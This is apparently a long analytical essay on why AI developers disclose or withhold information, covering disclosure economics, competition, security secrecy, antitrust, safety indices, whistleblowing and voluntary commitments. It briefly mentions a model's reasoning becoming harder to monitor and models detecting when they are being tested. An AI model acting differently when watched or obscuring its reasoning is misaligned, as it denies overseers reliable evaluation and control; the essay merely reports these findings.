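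For AI, the weakest assumption is that the audience will act, at least on the most serious risks. A hospital that buys an AI model wants to know how often it gives wrong answers, and can go elsewhere if the developer won't say. The hospital has much less reason to care whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon. Most people exposed to that risk aren't customers, so the developer can stay silent about it without losing many sales. By this reasoning, voluntary disclosure should be best on matters that customers care about. The high average score of business-focused developers on the transparency index gives this some support.

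Developers do publish unflattering results, such as OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The theory allows for this. If disclosure costs $10, a company that scores 25 out of 100 still discloses, because buyers would otherwise assume a worse score. But this probably isn't the whole explanation. Smith notes that managers in ordinary companies disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candor, fear lawsuits, or care about more than the current share price. All of these motives could also apply to AI companies.

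### When does a disclosure law make a difference?

Grossman concluded that if disclosure is free and buyers are rational, a law requiring it is unnecessary and may do harm. A broad duty to disclose everything important encourages companies to publish so much, in case someone sues them later, that buyers struggle to find what matters. But he urged "extreme caution" in applying this conclusion where disclosure is costly. He also accepted, in a footnote, that a law might help buyers who don't know what to ask. His example was a house, which can have too many possible defects for a buyer to ask about them all. AI models are similar to houses in this respect.

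Disclosure mandates therefore matter most where companies lose little by staying silent. If customers already demand a piece of information, a law requiring it will change little. It will change more where the risk falls on people who aren't customers, or where readers don't know that a test exists. A VoxEU column on the laboratory experiment recommends the milder policy of helping customers understand "the sound of silence". A regulator could do this by publishing a standard list of questions and marking the ones each company didn't answer. That wouldn't help much with risks that customers have no reason to care about.

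Reputation alone may not be enough either. *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009), a later study of the Los Angeles restaurants, found that chain membership and regular customers both gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but that the grade cards still improved hygiene significantly.

A mandate can't remove the cost of disclosure. In the example with a $10 cost, a law would force the bottom fifth of companies to spend $10 each to reveal their low quality. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on the kind of cost. A proprietary cost may be partly a gain for rivals, who can use the information to improve their own products, so society can lose less from disclosure than the company does. Money spent on paperwork brings no such gain. The law could also require a confidential report to a regulator, which avoids most of the proprietary cost but leaves buyers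 no better informed.

The effect of a disclosure law also depends on whether it requires companies to test or only to publish their results. Verrecchia mentions a 1985 paper by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite on how a duty to report results affects a company's incentive to gather them, and the example with 75 tested companies shows why such a duty could backfire. When companies are free to hide bad results, an untested company gets $33.30. A company that tests can disclose a good result and hide a bad one, so it gets $55.60 on average, about $22 more before the cost of the test.

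Now suppose a law requires companies to publish any test results they have, but doesn't require them to test. Only companies that haven't tested can stay silent, so buyers pay them $50. A company that tests must publish whatever it finds, and also receives $50 on average. Testing no longer raises the price a company can expect, so a company that cares only about price won't pay for it. AI developers have other reasons to test, including fixing problems before release, but a duty to publish without a duty to test would weaken the commercial reason.

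Requiring companies to test their models could lead them to publish the results without a further rule, provided that publishing places little burden on them. If everyone knows that every developer has run a given test, a company that stays silent can't pass for one that hasn't run it, and skeptical readers will assume that its model did badly. If readers aren't that skeptical, the law has to require both testing and publication. It also has to specify the test in some detail, or a company could meet both duties by choosing a test that its model was sure to pass.

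## What does competition lead companies to hide or publish?

OpenAI used to describe in some detail how it made its models. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the computation used to train it, and a table of the training data's sources and their proportions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left all of this out. It identified GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and mentioned public data, licensed data and training on human feedback. OpenAI said it withheld the rest because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

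OpenAI didn't rank its two reasons, competition and safety, in the report, but Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, told *The Verge* that week that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. His statement is unusually good evidence of motive, since a company gains little by admitting that the less noble reason is the main one.

OpenAI was more open about GPT-4's flaws, such as its tendency to make things up and its inability to learn from experience after release. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a comparison of OpenAI's models, credits the company with setting a precedent by presenting test scores, safety information and limitations together. The September 2026 system cards do the same.

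### What developers have published since GPT-4

Two months after OpenAI, Google also withheld the size of PaLM 2, although it had published the size of the original PaLM a year earlier. Developers of open-weight models, including Meta with Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek with V3, continued to publish more. OpenAI joined them in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since 2019.

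| Model | Parameters | Training computation | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ operations | Sources and proportions |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Public and licensed data |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 31 million GPU-hours | 15.6 trillion tokens, proportions by type |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 2.8 million GPU-hours | 14.8 trillion tokens |
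| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 117 billion | 2.1 million GPU-hours | "Trillions" of tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | "Diverse datasets" |

OpenAI disclosed the size and training computation of gpt-oss-120b but not of GPT-5, which it released two days later. The company had the same managers, rivals and legal duties that week, so a change in those can't explain the difference. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss-120b's weights can count its parameters, so OpenAI couldn't have hidden its size. But nobody can work out the training computation from the weights, so OpenAI disclosed that figure voluntarily. It most likely did so because gpt-oss-120b was smaller and less capable than GPT-5, and rivals had less to learn from how OpenAI made it.

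### What would a rival gain?

Training methods are probably the most useful information to a rival. A developer finds out which methods work by running a lot of experiments, many of which fail, and a competitor who reads about the successful methods can skip those experiments. Details of the data mix, such as how much code or mathematics a model was trained on and at what stage, also save a rival experiments. A rival could use a list of data suppliers to find out whom to approach for a license.

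A rival that knows how much computing power went into a model can compare that figure with the model's test scores. This would help it judge how much of the improvement came from more computing power and how much from better methods, and so whether to buy more chips or hire more researchers. Usage figures show which markets are growing and which customers a competitor might try to win over. Scores on public benchmarks reveal the least, because any rival with access to the model can run the same tests.

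Companies' disclosures fit this ranking fairly well, although fear of copyright suits could also explain their silence about data. Computing power fits worst, because the leading developers also withhold that figure even though it seems less useful to a rival than a training method.

Keeping training methods secret also has limits, because rivals can still learn from a model that a company sells access to. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a sponsor of the bill as saying that it is "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Distillation gives companies a reason to hide their models' full reasoning, as OpenAI does, even if they publish everything else.

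### How much of this do rivals already know?

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can publish whatever their competitors already know with little or no harm to their competitive position. Companies could give more sensitive information to the government, provided it can keep that information secure. Bommasani and colleagues believe that industry norms are still so immature that companies could disclose more without giving up much else. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

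AI companies can learn about their rivals from employees who change jobs, from shared suppliers and from testing each other's models. The public has none of these sources, so rivals probably know some of what companies call secret, while the public does not.

But it is hard to turn this into a rule. Lawmakers can't easily find out what rivals know, and a company that doesn't want to publish information has an incentive to claim that its rivals don't have it. Rivals also differ in what they know. A fact that is common knowledge at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could be unknown to a start-up or a foreign lab, and the leading companies may care more about keeping it from them than from each other.

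Delaying publication would address some of the concern about competitors. The field moves quickly enough that knowing how much computation was used to train a three-year-old model can't be much use to a competitor. If a company still refused to publish the figure, one could reasonably suspect that it was worried about something other than competition.

### Releasing first and documenting later

Competition can also reduce disclosure by making companies hurry. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and within days offered it to Gemini's free users, but didn't publish a model card until 16 April. Before then, Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's product lead, told *TechCrunch* that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published the card before general availability, but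 critics said it lacked detail. A full technical report followed in June.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI objected publicly. The nearest thing to an explanation came from Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, who said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card with results on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

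OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. OpenAI said the model didn't need its own card because it wasn't a frontier model, which is an argument about scope rather than time. Disclosure therefore depends heavily on a company's right to decide which releases need a system card.

Google and xAI both announced impressive benchmark scores on launch day. They had time to publish the results that would attract customers, so haste can't be the whole explanation. A company in a hurry probably drops the documents that matter least to its sales. If the safety tests were finished before release, as Doshi and Hendrycks both implied, the companies only had to write up the results and approve them for publication. A company may be reluctant to take a few weeks to do that when a rival is about to release something better.

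The claim that competition delayed Google's and xAI's model cards is still an inference, because no internal document has shown a manager at either company choosing speed over a model card. Later releases suggest that the delays were avoidable. Google published a card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of its release in November 2025, and xAI did the same for Grok 4.1, although neither faced noticeably less competition than before. Both had been criticized by then, and California had passed SB 53, so the reason for the change is unclear.

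### When competition favors openness

Customers are the main commercial reason to disclose, as the higher scores of business-focused developers suggest. A bank that builds a product on another company's model, for instance, will want documents it can show its auditors.

Pressure from customers to disclose doesn't necessarily help the public, because a large customer can get documents under a confidentiality agreement. A company has more reason to publish if it has many small customers, since it would otherwise have to answer the same questions repeatedly.

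Open-weight developers have other reasons to publish. People can't run a model without knowing its architecture, and they can adapt it more easily if they know how the developer trained it. Each outside programmer who builds tools for the model makes it more useful to everyone else. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 partly because it had described its methods in enough detail for others to try them.

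The evidence for a general link between open weights and disclosure has weakened. Bommasani and colleagues noted that open-weight developers scored higher on average in the 2024 index, especially on how they built their models, but that releasing the weights doesn't guarantee a higher score. In 2025, the open-weight developers Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged about 30, while Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which are more closed, each scored higher than that. The comparison is rough, because only some of these companies wrote their own reports.

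Meta and DeepSeek also disclosed less over time while continuing to release their models' weights. DeepSeek shared much about its methods but little about its data, so it only partly deserves its reputation for openness.

IBM, the highest scorer, also releases open weights. One difference is that IBM sells to cautious businesses and doesn't have the most capable model, so it offers good documentation as part of the product. A developer whose model is free and close to the best available can attract many users without good documentation. If that's right, companies that release open weights disclose more mainly when users need more persuading.

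### Is it security or business?

Companies sometimes withhold information because publishing it would help attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

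Anthropic had made a different choice in July, when it explained in detail two attacks that its researchers had found with the help of an AI model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard one. Neither attack affected any system in use.

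Security is a much better explanation than competition for why Anthropic withheld its methods. Its commercial interests were presumably much the same in both months. It stood to gain publicity from describing an impressive result, and to lose a little by showing rivals how it got there. But the danger was greater in December, because the weaknesses found that month are in cryptography that people rely on.

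The companies' other actions support this, because a company that was only protecting a trade secret would have had no reason to take them. They told the government, which can help defenders prepare, and the government mentioned the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December. They also urged everyone to move to newer standards without the same weaknesses, and brought forward their own move to the first half of 2027.

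The reason for leaving out the dates is less clear. Publishing them might help an adversary work out how capable a model has to be to find the weaknesses. It would also show competitors how quickly the companies' unreleased models are improving, and let outsiders check the claim that the companies reported the problem "promptly". The statement also sets no date for publishing the methods once the danger has passed. If the methods are still secret long after most of the internet has switched to the new standards, the security explanation will look weaker.

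Secrecy also makes the findings harder to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone could verify a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A more subtle result, like the one on AES, may need a machine-checkable proof and an expert to confirm that the right theorem was proved. The public can do neither when the method is secret. For a practical attack, the company could instead prove its claim without revealing the method by breaking a test key supplied by an outsider. This may not work for weaknesses that pose no immediate threat.

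Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies can safely publish general information about risks, but should warn the people who can fix a specific vulnerability before describing it in public. Most of what developers keep secret, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, can't be patched the way a flaw in encryption can. The safety argument for withholding that figure is that it might help others build dangerous models sooner. That may be true, but it would help competitors most, so the safety reason is almost impossible to separate from the commercial one.

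### What rivals may tell each other

Competition law also affects what developers disclose to each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to publish a system card runs little risk of violating it, but rivals who discuss their release plans run more, because the conversation might help them avoid competing.

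On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Six days after the essay, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. (SpaceXAI is the former xAI.)

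The complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. Stan notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that it cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They neither allege that the safety concerns are fake nor object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

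Even if the suit fails, it gives lawyers a reason to tell executives to say less about joint safety work. Staying quiet would deprive plaintiffs of easy evidence, though it wouldn't make an illegal agreement legal. The public would know less about cooperation that might affect it a great deal.

Under antitrust law, an agreement between companies to slow down is much harder to defend than an exchange of warnings about attackers. Just Security argues that uncertainty about the law discourages companies from exchanging even these warnings, using distillation as its main example. Companies can ask the authorities for advice in advance, but an answer often takes months. The Frontier Model Forum arranges some sharing, but SpaceXAI and smaller companies aren't members.

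Some lawmakers want to make such exchanges clearly legal. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), which would let American developers share more information about distillation and other security risks. Google endorsed it in a statement released by Senator Banks's office (2026). A House proposal, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would also cover some coordination that involves delay. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but Congress had enacted no exemption by the time of the September lawsuit.

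Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Most antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that reduce competition. Another opposed an exemption but conceded that fear of antitrust law might discourage useful cooperation.

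It isn't clear how much cooperation antitrust law has prevented. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems in the summer of 2025 and wrote about it on their blogs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). They used models that were already public, which avoided the most sensitive subject, unreleased products. Companies also have an interest in blaming antitrust law when they withhold information they would rather not share anyway.

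An antitrust exemption would let rivals tell each other more without requiring them to tell the public anything. Official guidance could let rivals share more and also inform the public. When companies ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration, it normally publishes their request along with its answer, so outsiders would at least learn what the companies proposed to discuss.

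## Do rankings, watchdogs and employees get companies to disclose more?

AI companies also care what researchers, journalists, politicians and their own staff think of them, so criticism can sometimes get a company to disclose more. This works only if someone notices that information is missing and people the company depends on, such as customers, investors, regulators or employees, care about it. The company also has to expect that staying silent will hurt it more than disclosing would.

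Outside pressure can fail at any point. Outsiders can't complain that a test is missing if they have never heard of it. They have noticed that the leading developers don't publish how much computation they use, but apparently nobody with power over those companies minds enough to make them. And a company with alarming test results may prefer to withhold them and face a few weeks of complaints about secrecy.

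### Does a bad grade lead to more disclosure?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop AI. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. In its summary of the July edition, the institute describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

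The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the areas they know about. They decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and the institute averages their grades. Only one of the six areas, information sharing, is mainly about disclosure.

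| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | D | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | No |

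Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one got a higher grade, four got a lower grade and three stayed the same. If the index put strong pressure on companies, more of them would probably have improved. But the grades cover much more than disclosure, and the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions.

The survey is better evidence that the index has an effect, because the institute publishes the answers. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although SB 53 already required it to report the worst ones to the state. Google described parts of a whistleblowing policy that it doesn't publish. Meta said it was developing a procedure for staff to report AI risks. As with the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2024, companies disclosed new information because someone asked them.

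It's less clear that the pressure is growing. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). He pointed out that there was little interest at first and that more than half the companies now take part. But the institute had already celebrated the participation of five companies in a December 2025 press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The number was still five in July, out of nine companies instead of eight. Companies that expect to fail anyway have little reason to respond, and xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, stopped.

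The index also can't put much pressure on companies over information that all of them hide, because none of them gets a worse grade for hiding it. The institute chose indicators on which it could see differences between companies. It left out spending on security to protect model weights, for example, because companies rarely disclose it.

Companies can also find reasons to dismiss a bad grade. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether its staff or leaders endorsed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. A company that hides nothing can do badly on the second because it disagrees with the institute. Axios notes that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of action on AI risk. Mistral, which received an F, objected that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can add their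 own safeguards, and customers who agree won't be put off by the grade.

Some companies published fuller safety frameworks before the index's July edition. However, the Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so little of the change can be credited to the index.

### When has criticism changed what a company publishes?

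xAI's response to two scandals in 2025 is one of the clearer cases. A chatbot's system prompt is the set of standing instructions it receives before a user types anything. In February, a change to the prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok, led it to censor political content. In May, another change led it to make racially charged statements. xAI said that nobody had authorized the changes, published Grok's system prompts and promised to keep them up to date.

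Every condition held here. Users could see that something was wrong, the story embarrassed xAI in front of them, and publishing a few pages of instructions had little downside for xAI. But when the Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026, xAI had last updated the published prompts in December 2025. Either xAI hadn't changed its prompts for about six months, which would be unusual for a chatbot in active development, or it had stopped publishing the changes once the criticism died down.

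Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. In May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the published versions left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. The institute found that the 2026 versions still left them out. The omission matters to people who study prompts closely, but probably not to many of Anthropic's customers.

A longer campaign concerned whistleblowing policies, which tell staff how to report wrongdoing and what protection they can expect. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit founded in Berlin, wanted companies to publish theirs. The main events were:

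- **October 2024:** OpenAI publishes its policy after a dispute over its agreements with staff.
- **July 2025:** The initiative launches its campaign, with more than 35 signatories.
- **Late September 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections.
- **November 2025:** The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic plans to share more of its policy soon.
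- **December 2025:** Anthropic publishes a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not its policies on other misconduct.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 comes into force.
- **12 January 2026:** OpenAI issues a revised policy.

Anthropic was under some regulatory pressure when it published its whistleblowing policy. SB 53 was about to require an anonymous reporting channel, and the company had signed the European Union's code of practice, which mentions putting the policy on the company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) is therefore too generous in calling Anthropic the first AI company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal.

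The law can't be the whole explanation either. Google, xAI and Mistral had signed the same part of the European code, but none had published a full policy by June 2026. SB 53 requires companies to have a reporting channel but not to publish their policies. The campaign probably did influence Anthropic, which already wanted a reputation for safety, but it had much less success with companies that didn't want one.

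The AI Whistleblower Initiative argues that companies lose nothing by publishing these policies, because they don't contain trade secrets. If so, companies that keep them private must not expect much damage from doing so. Embarrassment about the contents doesn't explain Google's decision very well. The Future of Life Institute gave Google's policy an average of 5.6 out of 10 for quality, based mostly on its survey answers, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic's and 5.4 for OpenAI's. (The initiative supported this part of the index, so the ranking and the campaign aren't independent.)

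Criticism can also make a company more defensive. Karl Koch, the initiative's founder, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company sent the initiative a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He didn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it in private. Watchdogs commonly face this problem, since they may have to keep quiet about a company's behavior to have any chance of changing it.

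### Do job candidates make companies copy their rivals?

Employees have more power over a developer than most critics do, because the developer needs their skills and its rivals are trying to hire them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that this leads companies to copy each other's good practices. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

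The idea is plausible, but Amodei is not a neutral source. The claim supports Anthropic's main justification for building powerful AI, which is that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer, and it helps Anthropic appeal to job candidates. Amodei doesn't name a practice or a rival when he makes the claim, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

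Publication dates allow a rough test. If Amodei is right, companies should often start publishing something after Anthropic does.

| What companies publish | Anthropic | Others, as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed account of how the model should behave | May 2023 | OpenAI in May 2024; Meta had promised one; Google and xAI had none |
| System prompts | August 2024 | xAI in 2025, after its scandals; OpenAI, Google and Meta had published none |
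| Whistleblowing policy | December 2025, in part | OpenAI in October 2024; Google, Meta and xAI had not published a full one |

Only the first row fits the claim reasonably well, and even there OpenAI took a year to follow and Google still hadn't after three. OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy 14 months before Anthropic did, then revised it after Anthropic's came out. *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, in The Information, presents the revision as a response to Anthropic, but SB 53 had just come into force and could also explain the timing. There is no direct evidence that job candidates influenced any of these decisions.

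These cases count against "almost without fail" as a description of what companies publish. They don't refute Amodei's broader claim, since candidates may care more about things outsiders can't see, such as how much computing power safety researchers get. A better test would be to ask people who had turned down job offers what reasons they gave, then check whether the practices they mentioned spread faster than others.

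Even if the mechanism works, the public may not learn much from it. A company can answer a candidate's questions in an interview, under a confidentiality agreement. Someone who chooses an employer for its safety research may not care whether the company publishes the sources of its training data.

### What have employees revealed?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement whose only request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories didn't ask their employers to publish anything. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so this was hardly a case of employees opposing management.

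The statement's signatories said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. It's useful to know that so many employees were willing to sign it, but they included no measurements or internal documents that would let an outsider judge whether they were right.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic got far more attention. On 8 September, he posted on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). More than 100 million people had seen the posts by the next day.

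Coxon warned about where the race was heading and didn't accuse Anthropic of hiding anything specific. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) calls him a whistleblower, but he said in the same interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He also said models detect when they are being tested, but the companies had already disclosed this in their system cards. Neither news report mentions a demand that Anthropic publish more.

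The most informative disclosure came from Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team, and who publicly backed Coxon. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. The extinction estimate is his opinion, but the lack of a plan is a fact about the company, from someone in a position to know. Coxon's post seems to have prompted him to say so in public.

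Four days after the post, Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development, in which he also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. The timing is only weak evidence that Coxon caused this. Anthropic had already announced that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, and Amodei probably didn't devise a three-step international plan in four days. The attention may have affected when he published the essay or how much he promised.

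An employee who resigns could reveal more if they had worked on the company's disclosures. Someone who wrote system cards, for example, would know what the cards left out and could point to a missing test or a misleading passage. If that person criticized only the company's culture, the company could answer in equally general terms.

The attention a resignation gets is a poor measure of how much it reveals. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million. Lichtenberg attributes the greater reach of Coxon's post largely to timing, because the public had turned against data centers that year. He also notes that people may believe a claim, true or not, mainly because they keep seeing it.

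Politicians in the United States and Britain responded to Coxon within about two days, mostly by talking about pauses, bans and treaties. A general warning tends to produce general demands like these, whereas a complaint about a missing document gives the company something specific to publish.

### What keeps staff quiet?

Most employees sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal what they learn at work. Companies have a legitimate reason to require these, since staff know valuable trade secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals no secret. Someone bound by one may be unable to say that a published system card is misleading.

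In May 2024, OpenAI was criticized for requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. It later dropped the requirement. In July, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from raising such concerns. It published its whistleblowing policy three months later.

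OpenAI's removal of the equity terms is stronger evidence that exposure changes what companies do than anything that followed Coxon's resignation. Critics had objected to specific terms in specific documents, and the people most affected were OpenAI's own employees, whose goodwill it needed. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements that July, so the dispute may have influenced more than one company.

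Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook who wrote a memoir critical of the company. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and each breach could cost her $50,000. The book isn't mainly about AI, but people who work on AI at Meta can see what might happen to them if they criticize the company.

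Owning shares in a company can discourage employees from criticizing it, even when no agreement forbids them to. Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told Axios that this left him with nothing to gain from a higher valuation, although he still had equity in OpenAI. A colleague with several years' worth of shares would have more to lose by damaging the company, especially just before it sells shares to the public.

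Reporting a problem internally carries risks too. The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites US securities regulator figures in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. These figures don't measure how likely retaliation is, and one would expect most victims to have started internally because about 75% of people in successful cases did too.

SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report problems. According to the Future of Life Institute, a company may not retaliate against these employees for telling the authorities that it has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates on its investigation to the person who raised the concern.

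These protections are narrower than those in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Transformer reports that SB 53 defines employees more narrowly and sets a higher threshold for what information they can disclose. Anthropic supported SB 53, but The Information reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

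Company policies can fill some of the gaps, but they vary. The Future of Life Institute scored how well each company's policy protects staff who report that the company deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, or suppressed safety results. Anthropic, Google and Meta got 10 out of 10, and OpenAI got 2. Meta scored zero on whether its policy states that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent reports about safety. None of the companies scored any points for tracking how well its reporting system works, such as how many staff use it or suffer retaliation.

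Suppose a tester discovers that a system card leaves out a worrying result. If the omission breaks SB 53, or conceals a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the law's whistleblower provisions protect a covered employee who tells the authorities, but they don't cover posting the result on X. If the result concerns a lesser harm, such as bad medical advice, the tester may have to rely on general whistleblower laws or the company's own policy.

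## Have companies kept their voluntary promises to disclose?

Where no law requires disclosure, outsiders have to rely on companies' promises. Leading developers have made three joint sets of promises to governments: at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. The developers have kept many of these promises, at least roughly, but most were too vague for anyone to tell when a company had broken them.

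| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 2026 |
| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies |
| What they promised to publish | A report on each major new model | A safety framework | Nothing |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None reported |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | An outside auditor, who reports to the company's board |

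### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, on subjects from cybersecurity to watermarking. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined them in September, and Apple did in July 2024. Only one of the commitments was a promise to publish information. Each company would report the capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses and risks to society of every significant new model, along with the results of safety tests.

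The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. Read literally, it did not cover a new model that was weaker than GPT-4. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers. The team attributed many of the disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

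The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

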